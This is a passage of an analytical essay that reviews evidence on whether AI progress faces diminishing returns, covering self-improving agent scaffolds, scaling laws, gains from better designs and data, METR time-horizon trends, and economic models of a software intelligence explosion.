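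With the starting scaffold, the models solved an average of 67.6% of the tasks in one attempt and 82.0% in at least one of five separate attempts. Automatically improving the scaffold raised the single-attempt average to only 69.7%, and solved 79.0% in at least one of its five attempts. When Wang and colleagues improved the scaffold on some tasks and tested it on 34 others, the average success rate was 63.2% both before and after the improvement.

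*Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) similarly found that extra computation or overfitting to the practice tasks explained a large share of the gains from improved scaffolds in many settings. Tan and colleagues reported large gains on Terminal-Bench, but with different models and a different method. It is therefore unclear how much a better scaffold can add on that benchmark.

Editable scaffolds helped much more in unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. Wang and colleagues compared a fixed scaffold with one that the model could rewrite as it played, allowing the same number of actions with each. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with the fixed scaffold and 77.5 with the editable one, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1 and 38.2. The models built tools for exploring, including one that compared successive images of the game.

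The games left more room for improvement than the terminal tasks, and they gave the models detailed feedback. But each scaffold was for a single game, so these results don't show that the improvements would carry over to other games.

Yang and Xu's experiment shows that gains can fail to carry over to new tasks or other models. They also tried a simpler improver that kept every change without testing it. By the third round, the arm was still getting better at its practice tasks, but its success on new kinds of task had halved. Even a set of rules that had passed the tests lowered a different model's successes from 21 to 13 out of 99. That model followed a rule about lowering the gripper in one movement but miscalculated the height, and it didn't adopt the original model's helpful habit of combining actions.

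A curve can also look flat because the experiment was too short. *Evo-Bench* (2026) gave two models 24, 36 or 48 hours to improve agents' scaffolds. Both models' overall scores kept rising with more time. On the validation tasks, Qwen3.7-Max improved almost linearly, while GLM-5.2 improved steeply up to 36 hours and then levelled off. Three time budgets are too few to establish the shape of either curve, but the results are a reason not to treat the first plateau as permanent.

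### Does the model set the limit?

Tan and colleagues argue that a system like theirs is a "closed amplifier". The model diagnoses its own failures, writes its own training data and proposes its own changes, so the system can only make better use of abilities the model already has. Going beyond those abilities requires outside information, such as a document, a measurement or advice from a person.

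Their shrinking gains fit this explanation. But a test that shows which attempts succeeded also provides outside information, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, and a system can learn a great deal from it over many attempts. Zhang and colleagues cite programs that became superhuman at Go and chess by playing against themselves, using fixed, human-designed learning algorithms. A fixed improver can therefore take a system very far when the network keeps learning and every game has a clear result.

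A scaffold has less room for improvement, because it stores what the system learns as text and code that the same model must then understand and use. The Self-Taught Optimizer's decline with weaker models is a sign of this. Better tools and notes can still let a fixed model do some tasks it couldn't do alone, but the fact that the model stays fixed is a good reason to expect diminishing returns from editing the scaffold.

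AI laboratories use current models to help build the next ones. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, is a small example with a measured effect. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the system builds on the best ones. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up a large calculation used in training Gemini, which made the calculation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

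Gemini had therefore helped to make its own training more efficient, but people chose the problem and designed the test. The effect was also far too small to sustain itself, because a model trained with 1% more computation would hardly be better at finding the next saving.

Researchers at the laboratories report much larger effects on their own work. When Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, they said they used its Claude models for about 60% of their work and estimated that this made them about 50% more productive. Such estimates can be badly wrong. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but afterwards believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to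 measure the effect instead of asking people to estimate it.

Even an accurate measurement of coding speed would overstate how much a model speeds up research as a whole, because of the bottlenecks Thorstad described. To find out whether each new model speeds up research by more than the last, a laboratory could give similar projects to teams using successive models and measure how long each team takes to reach the same result.

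## How has AI capability responded to more compute and better design?

Outside controlled experiments, companies train larger models on more data, redesign them, and use earlier models to help with the work, all at the same time. Compute is the easiest input to count. OpenAI used about 70 times as much compute to train GPT-3 as GPT-2, and about 70 times as much to train GPT-4 as GPT-3. Each new model was clearly better than the last.

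In 2020, OpenAI's researchers published formulas that predict such improvements. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or compute. For compute, it was roughly

loss = constant / compute^0.05

To halve the loss (the penalty for giving the real next token a low probability), compute^0.05 has to double. That means multiplying compute by 2^(1/0.05), which is 2^20, or about a million. A single doubling of compute takes only 3.4% off the loss. Starting from a loss of 6, the formula gives:

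| Compute | Loss | Fall since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | |
| 1,000 | 4.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 million | 3.01 | 1.24 |
| 1 billion | 2.13 | 0.88 |

Each thousandfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before. Later scaling laws also include a fixed minimum loss, because even a perfect model couldn't predict every word that people write. The total gain, measured by loss, is therefore limited.

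In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord takes this as evidence of extremely poor returns. Accuracy, defined as 1 divided by the loss, grows only as the twentieth root of compute, and computer scientists would normally consider a method impractical if its resource needs rose so steeply. Ord still thinks the companies had good reasons to keep going, because they had room to spend thousands of times more and the eventual benefits might be worth it.

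The economist Scott Sumner made a similar point about data in Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, after Bloomberg reported in November 2024 that OpenAI's new model Orion had disappointed the company. Sumner reasoned that someone who had absorbed ten good economics books wouldn't know even twice as much after a hundred more. Gwern replied in the comments that everyone in the field already knew this, that returns had diminished from the start, and that companies had used the fitted curves to plan their models. On this view, diminishing returns are news only if a model does worse than the curve predicts, as *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* also says.

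Gwern pointed out that even a shortfall could have several causes. Training might have gone wrong, or the company might have increased compute only 10-fold when earlier generations had increased it 100-fold. A model might also predict text as well as expected but do no better on benchmarks. Gwern's test is the right way to tell whether a scaling law still holds, but it doesn't answer Ord's point, because a model that matches the scaling law exactly still needs a million times the compute to halve its loss.

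Predictions of this kind can also fail because people find better ways to use a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that about 65% of AI-written programs worked with a computing budget of $10 million, and about 75% with $100 million. It projected about 80% for a billion dollars and 90% for a trillion. But record scores were already higher than those projections, because people had used existing models more inventively.

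### How a small fall in loss can bring a new ability

Loss is an average over tokens on a logarithmic scale, so a small change compounds over a long answer. If the loss falls by 0.1, the model gives the actual next token about 10.5% more probability on average, and a 100-token passage becomes about 22,000 times as probable.

Average loss can also hide a large change in one skill. If one token in every thousand depends on knowing how to carry a digit in a sum, and the probability a model gives to the correct token in those cases rises from 1% to 90%, its average loss falls by only 0.0045.

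*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that models with the same loss tend to do equally well on tasks, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more text. In the best cases, the task score follows a simple curve as the loss falls. In others, an ability appears suddenly, or the score gets worse before it improves.

How much a higher score matters also depends on the task. Lewis argues that in making scientific breakthroughs, for example, any success rate above zero would be transformative and further increases would matter much less. So we can't tell from a flattening loss curve whether a model's usefulness is flattening too.

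### More practice and longer answers

Since 2024, companies have also spent compute in two newer ways. The first is a form of reinforcement learning in which a model that has already learned to predict text (pretraining) practises on problems whose answers a program can check. The second is to have the model write more reasoning before it answers, which takes extra compute every time somebody uses it.

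OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model, showed that its score on a contest for strong high-school mathematicians rose steadily with more compute for either reinforcement learning or answering questions. The compute scales were logarithmic, so these steady gains required exponentially more compute. Using 100 times as much compute for answering raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord estimates that going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times as much compute.

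The early gains from reinforcement learning took little extra compute because companies were doing so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total by only about 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the total 5.5 times as large. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point. Three months later, Ord concluded that gains from reinforcement learning for little extra compute were nearly over.

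Returns fall partly because a model learns less from its practice problems as it gets better at solving them. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common training method in which the model tries each problem several times and learns from the difference between its good and bad attempts. If all the attempts succeed, or all fail, it learns nothing from that problem. With eight independent attempts, the chance of getting both successes and failures is more than 99% for a problem the model solves half the time, but only about 8% for one it solves 99% of the time.

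Wang and colleagues propose a small model that uses little compute to predict which problems are worth trying. If a quarter of the problems were useful, and the predictions were perfect and took almost no compute, training would need only about a quarter of the compute. They expect the useful share to fall as models improve, and suspect that this accounts for part of the diminishing returns in scaling laws. This is still a hypothesis, but it is a reason to think that the scaling curve depends on how a company chooses its problems as well as on how much it spends.

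A company pays for training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. If a model needs 30 times as many tokens to reach a certain score, each answer at that level costs about 30 times as much.

### Do better designs help more at larger scale?

Researchers often measure a new design by its compute multiplier, which is how many times as much compute the old design would need to reach the same loss. If the multiplier is 2 at every size, the new design needs half as much compute, but the returns to compute stay the same. The returns improve if the multiplier grows with size.

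*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared hundreds of models and estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small networks with and without the main inventions of the period (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). Most individual changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 2.

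The transformer itself was the exception, because its advantage over the previous leading design for language, the LSTM, grew with compute. An LSTM reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes more compute. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations, the trend value for notable models in 2023, and estimated that switching from the LSTM to an early transformer would reduce the compute needed by a factor of 352 at that scale.

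Another 3.7-fold gain came from better dividing compute between model size and the amount of training text, and this gain also grew with scale. All the other improvements the researchers counted gave only about a 2.6-fold gain together. The combined gain from all sources was about 3,360-fold, well short of 22,000-fold but much closer to it than an estimate based on the small networks alone.

The separate gains also overlapped. Multiplying the effects of the individual changes predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, but the combined improvement was only 7.9-fold. Turchin assumed that 30 separate doublings would multiply in full, which these gains did not.

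The factor of 352 is uncertain because no network in these experiments had more than 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute, and a pattern found in tiny networks may not continue that far. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that a better-tuned LSTM might do better at large sizes.

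If the result is right, the apparent speed of progress depends on which old design it is measured against. Suppose a company trains transformers with the same improved design every year, on ever more compute. Their efficiency would grow by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but would stay at twice that of an ordinary transformer. The growing advantage over the LSTM would come entirely from using more compute.

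More recent work found a multiplier that also grows with scale. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, started with a network of modest depth and added layers partway through training by copying its middle blocks and training the copies separately. An ordinary transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute to match the grown network at 10^18 arithmetic operations, and 1.55 times as much at 10^20. They then trained a model with eight times the compute of their largest earlier run, and its loss was slightly lower than their formula predicted.

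That is good evidence that design can change the returns to compute, but the change is small. For every tenfold increase in compute, the new design's advantage grew by about 9%. Chen and colleagues project a multiplier of 2.7 at 10^25 operations, the budget of a large modern training run. A company using this design would still see its returns diminish, but slightly more slowly.

Other improvements, such as better optimisers (the rules that adjust a network's connections during training), may not become more effective as models grow. Wen, Hall and Ma (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared ten optimisers and found that the fastest had a smaller advantage in larger models. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady advantage for optimisers of the same type, as long as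 the researchers adjusted the settings properly for each model size.

| Change | Multiplier at a smaller scale | Multiplier at a larger scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 7.9 | 29 |
| Adding layers during training | 1.30 | 1.55 |
| New optimisers (Wen and colleagues) | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| New optimisers, settings adjusted for size | about 1.4 | about 1.4 |

The last two rows cover similar model sizes, from 100 or 200 million parameters to a little over a billion. When one optimiser's settings were adjusted in a different way, its advantage fell below 1.1 at the largest size. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that reusing a standard transformer's settings hid the improvement from one of their designs. Some apparent diminishing returns may therefore come from poor tuning.

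Longer training might also matter. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), two of the new optimisers kept a roughly constant advantage over the standard one as small models were trained on more text. A third started behind those two but caught up.

Estimates for mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, also differ. Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant multiplier of 2, based on earlier work. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) finds that the advantage grows with compute and predicts a multiplier above 7 at 10^22 operations.

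If the most valuable designs bring large benefits only at scale, progress in design depends partly on spending. A researcher with a small budget could test such a design, see little benefit and abandon it. And if companies stopped increasing their compute, they would miss some of the further gains that more compute would bring from designs they already have.

### Better data

Better training text may have mattered more than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with each combination of published designs and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data reduced the compute needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

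If those gains multiplied, the total would be about 44-fold. But when Patel and Han changed the data and the design together, the improvement was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The gains seem to overlap here as well.

These results probably understate the benefit of better designs for the largest models. Much design work has gone into keeping huge training runs stable, which doesn't help small models. Careful selection of text, however, may matter less for a large model, which has room to learn from almost everything. Most of the newer collections were better selections from the same web pages, a supply that will eventually run out unless companies can generate useful text with AI or buy it.

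Epoch AI's best guess is that improvements in algorithms and data, including those made after pretraining, together cut the compute needed for a given capability about 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold. At that rate, efficiency would have risen a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, though the two models' designs aren't very different. Epoch AI thinks much of this gain comes from better data and from designs that help more at larger scale, but it isn't sure that these are enough to explain a million-fold gain.

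### Capability over time

The time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, has grown exponentially. In METR's original data, it doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025. Growth then seems to have sped up. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, horizons were growing about 10-fold a year by early 2026, compared with about 3-fold before 2024. That would shorten the doubling time from about 7.6 months to 3.6.

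AI capability rose faster than forecasters expected. In January 2026, when the longest measured time horizon was about 5 hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra 2026). Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the 95% range was 5.3 to 66 hours because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test.

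The growth rate is more certain than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would move the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope. METR may also have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which could change the slope. For 26 of its 31 longest tasks, METR estimated the human time instead of measuring it.

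Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by roughly 18 points a year between its two reference models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130 points, first released in June 2024) and GPT-5 (150 points, released in August 2025). Two models are too few to calculate an error range. METR examined AECI, an index of benchmark scores for Anthropic's models, and estimated that progress had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

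In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says AI itself probably caused much of that acceleration, but it found no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check this, because Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

All this progress came with rapidly growing inputs. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. We can compare this with the growth in time horizon by treating the horizon as proportional to compute raised to some power. A power of 1 means that doubling compute doubles the horizon, and a power below 1 means that returns diminish.

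| Inputs counted | Growth per year | Power if horizons grow 3-fold a year | Power if they grow 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute only | 4.1-fold | 0.78 | 1.63 |
| Compute, plus 3-fold better methods and data | 12-fold | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Compute, plus 10-fold better methods and data | 41-fold | 0.30 | 0.62 |

If we count only compute, returns were diminishing before 2024 and have been increasing since. If we also count better methods and data, returns diminish in both periods, though less sharply since 2024. The table assumes that compute kept growing at the same pace, but Epoch AI notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute. If so, recent returns to training compute were even higher than the table shows, and other inputs, such as practice, better data and longer answers, probably accounted for more of the improvement.

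Steady progress over time is therefore compatible with sharply diminishing returns. Suppose capability rises by one point whenever compute grows tenfold. A company that multiplies its compute by 4.1 every year will gain about 0.6 points a year for as long as it can afford to. If it instead adds the same amount of compute each year, capability will rise by 0.30 points from the first year to the second, but by only 0.04 from the tenth to the eleventh. The steady gains in the first case depend on exponential growth in spending and would shrink if that growth stopped.

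By November 2026, METR's tests had not shown the slowdown that some had predicted from the rising price of reinforcement learning. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities most useful for AI research are still growing quickly but are getting harder to measure. Their update also added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to the tests.

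Work inside companies may be a tougher test than benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons inferred from benchmark trends with OpenAI's and Google's figures for real work by their own staff. At an 80% success rate, the inferred horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

If the ratio were constant, real work would lag behind the benchmarks, but progress could be just as fast on both. However, Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, and the horizons are inferred rather than measured directly, but this is a good reason not to assume that benchmark doubling times also apply to ordinary work.

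### Mathematics and forecasting

Very hard problems are a useful check on benchmarks because models are less likely to solve them all. Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that OpenAI posted the manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, on 6 October 2026. They contained solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with one prompt each, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*.

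That is a success rate of about 9%, which would be a poor score on an ordinary benchmark, but it amounts to hundreds of results in mathematics, where one solution can settle a question for good. A single model's result doesn't show how capability changes with compute. To measure the returns, OpenAI would have to give the same 4,000 problems to earlier and later models and report the compute each used. The remaining problems should be harder for later models, so even a much better model might add fewer solutions than this one did.

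AI has caught up with professional forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, on questions from May to August 2026. The gap was about as small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

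Since the gap can't shrink much further, the next few comparisons should be more informative than the last few. If AI forecasters pull ahead, human performance was not a limit. If the teams stay level, both may be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, as Lawrence's argument about forecasting suggests, or AI progress in forecasting may have slowed for some other reason. Two ties a few months apart aren't enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations.

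Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning is a likely cause, because a program can check a sum or run a piece of code millions of times a day, but nobody can check that quickly whether a new research direction was a good choice.

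METR's newer tests support the same conclusion. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Forecasting doesn't fit neatly into either group. It takes judgement, and the answer to a new question may not be known for months, but AI forecasters have improved rapidly. They can practise on past questions whose answers are known. This kind of practice is harder to arrange for choosing research directions or for philosophy.

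METR's result also can't show how fast models are improving at designing evaluations. If the staff judge only whether a design is useful, models could get steadily better for years and still score zero. METR could instead ask its staff to rank designs by successive models without knowing which model wrote each one. That would show whether progress on open-ended work is slow or just hasn't produced useful results yet.

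## Can progress keep its pace if each improvement yields less?

Capability has risen steadily while companies multiplied their training compute about fourfold a year, and they can't afford to do that forever. When spending levels off, progress will slow unless something else compensates. AI might, either by adding to the number of researchers or by shortening the time between improvements.

Progress can speed up even if each improvement yields less than the last, as long as the time each one takes falls faster than its yield. Suppose the first improvement to a system adds 10 points and takes a year, and each later one adds 10% less than the one before but takes 20% less time. The second adds 9 points in 0.8 years, a rate of 11.25 points a year, and the third adds 8.1 points in 0.64 years, or about 12.7 points a year.

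Whether progress "keeps its pace" also depends on whether we mean equal amounts or equal percentages. In the growth equation from the first section (speed of improvement = k × A^r), the exponent r determines how long each doubling of capability takes compared with the one before:

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Shape of growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | straight line |
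| 1/2 | 1.41 times as long | square of time |
| 1 | the same | exponential |
| 3/2 | 0.71 times as long | infinite at a finite date |
| 2 | half as long | infinite at a finite date |

Progress by equal amounts each year requires an r of only 0, while progress by equal percentages requires an r of 1. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) predicts that exponential growth in effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) will lead to capability growth that is linear, exponential or somewhere in between. It suggests that only self-improvement could make growth faster than exponential.

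### Where the exponent comes from

Many recent models of self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

speed of improvement = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The other exponent, β, is above 0 and represents ideas getting harder to find.

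With a fixed number of researchers, r is 1 − β, which is below 1, so the percentage growth rate falls as technology advances. People have kept technology growing by adding more and more researchers.

If AI systems do the research, better software supplies the extra researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A allows the same computers to run twice as many AI researchers. L then rises in proportion to A, and the equation becomes

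speed of improvement = constant × A^(1 + λ − β)

Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means that added research effort raises output faster than ideas get harder to find. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Doubling efficiency then multiplies research output by 1.52 and the difficulty of each further percentage gain by 1.32, so the growth rate rises by 15%. If β were 0.8, difficulty would rise by a factor of 1.74 and the growth rate would fall by 13%.

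Ord, writing for Forethought, points out that this models an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent, so Ord treats the model as something of a lower bound. But the model may also be too generous. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that in the model enough weak researchers can replace a strong one, so enough first-year computer-science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

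### How many doublings does research buy?

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to find out which force is stronger. They also use the letter r, but for the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. We can call their r the doubling ratio and the r in the growth equation the growth exponent.

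In Jones's model, the doubling ratio is λ/β when research effort grows steadily. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the doubling ratio is 1.5 and the growth exponent is 1.2. Both measures equal 1 when λ equals β and exceed 1 when λ is larger.

If the doubling ratio is 2, total research effort has to grow only 1.41-fold to double efficiency again. The AI workforce has already doubled, so the next doubling takes less time than the last. If the ratio is 1/2, total effort has to grow fourfold, and each doubling takes longer than the last even though the workforce keeps doubling.

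To estimate the ratio, Eth and Davidson compared the growth of efficiency in several fields with the growth of research effort, mostly using estimates by Epoch AI:

| Field | Doubling ratio |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Solving logic puzzles | 3.5 |
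| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The image-recognition figure is the most relevant to AI, but it ranges from 0.8 to 2.4 and uses the number of researchers in the field as a measure of effort. The last figure, 4, is much rougher. It comes from dividing the median annual improvement in algorithms for large problems, 28%, by the annual growth in the number of American programmers and computer-science graduates, about 7%. For language models, Tadepalli lists a later estimate of 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21.

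Eth and Davidson then adjusted for what these figures leave out. Improvements made after a model's main training might double the ratio, and new abilities might double it again. Their best guess was 1 to 4, which they cut to between 0.5 and 2 because the historical gains came while researchers' computing power was also growing. These adjustments are judgements. Since the final range runs from half the threshold to twice it, it is good evidence that an explosion is possible but very weak evidence about whether one would happen.

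Progress could jump even if the ratio is below 1. Eth and Davidson estimate that the computers needed to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. With that many copies working as researchers, software alone might improve AI for a year or so at about the rate that software, hardware and spending now achieve together, after which growth would slow.

Tadepalli's newer estimate separates two conditions that the doubling ratio combines. AI must get more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and it must also become able to do more of them. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks left to humans would limit progress, while expanding the range of tasks alone would spread a fixed stock of computers over more work. Each condition has its own ratio, and both ratios must exceed 1.

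Tadepalli's central estimate of the ratio is 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for the range of tasks (0.60 to 8.22). Both ratios exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations that drew each input from its plausible range. Tadepalli warns that the 49% figure isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

The second ratio is also uncertain. It is based on METR's time horizons and the assumption that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only humans could do before. That seems optimistic if AI is improving more slowly at open-ended work than at the tasks METR can score. A more useful result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Both conditions held in 85% of the simulations in the top fifth for efficiency growth, and in none of those in the bottom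 fifth.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Jones also co-authored the best-known evidence on the other side. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) studied a range of industries, products and companies, and everywhere they looked, research effort was rising while research productivity fell. One of their examples is the eighteenfold fall in chip research productivity that Thorstad cites, which The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts at about 6.8% a year.

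By the same figures, chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, which is a high doubling ratio. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of about 7 for computing hardware in general and 5 for graphics chips, though they suspect both are somewhat too high.

Bloom and colleagues give strong evidence that β is above 0, but Jones's equation already assumes this. Acceleration depends on whether β is above λ, and in chips β seems to have been well below λ. People, rather than the chips themselves, designed each new generation, and the number of those people grew slowly, so chip density didn't explode.

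Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s, and the next doubling will make them 64 million times as dense. On that view, it isn't surprising that such a large step takes more work than the first. The objection depends partly on counting transistors, since the latest doubling added far more of them than the first but was the same percentage increase.

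### When there aren't enough computers for experiments

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, and software can't increase the number of chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training of its products. If every idea needs a large experiment, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for compute.

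Eth and Davidson think researchers could partly get around this bottleneck. More efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same computers can run more experiments. Small experiments can also replace large ones. For example, OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. And a large AI workforce could check each experiment for bugs, choose the most promising ones and stop the others early.

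How far this would go depends on whether research effort can replace compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is above 1, enough research effort can make up for missing compute, but if it is below 1, there is a limit to what research effort can achieve without more compute.

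Whitfill and Wu used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate how easily researchers can replace compute, and got opposite results depending on how they measured compute. When they counted raw compute, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which means researchers could easily replace it. When they counted how many experiments a company could run near the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

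Two trends explain the disagreement. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and companies bought far more of it per researcher, which looks like substitution of compute for researchers. But the largest models grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive.

Choosing between the answers is hard because the data consist of 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was a third of its training compute each year. If the second answer is right, a software explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, since progress would then explode even with a fixed number of human researchers.

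Fixed hardware would matter even more if the best new designs help only at larger scale, as the transformer did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model where capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and software quality. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising software quality to 1,000 leaves capability at 100, because there isn't enough compute to use the better software. But researchers may have found so many designs that depend on scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If hardware were fixed, they would have reason to look for other kinds of designs.

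Cunningham and colleagues also roughly estimated whether the whole loop is currently strong enough to sustain itself. A one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index requires software that is about 15% more efficient. They assume that 15% more research effort would eventually produce that gain. Each one-point rise therefore has to make AI research at least 15% more productive to lead to the next.

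They put the actual figure at about 9% per point, based on a 16-point rise in the index between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 and a fourfold gain in productivity over that period. The fourfold gain is Anthropic engineers' own estimate and is probably too high, so the true figure may well be lower.

At 9%, each point leads to about 0.6 of another, so one extra point from outside the loop would add 0.6, then 0.36 and so on, for a total of about 2.5 points including the first. The feedback would speed up progress but couldn't sustain it alone. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is growing, so they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

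Part of any acceleration could be temporary. AI may be much better at improving some parts of a system than others, and some parts have little room left to improve. For example, if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better programming can at most double its speed. But companies can also use money from better AI to buy more computers, which adds a second, slower feedback loop.

### How long does each round take?

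The other bottleneck Eth and Davidson examine is the training time for each new generation of AI, which can be several months. They argue that better software can shorten it. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, for example, a company could cut the time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to make a better model. If every training run were shorter than the last, training time could approach zero.

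Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, calculates what happens if the rounds don't get shorter. Like the 0.6 above, Burtsev's "reproduction number" compares how much an improvement helps later research with how much harder that research has become. If the number is above 1, the effects of an improvement grow each round, but by no more than that factor, even with unlimited research effort. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and six-month rounds, they would grow at most 2.25-fold a year.

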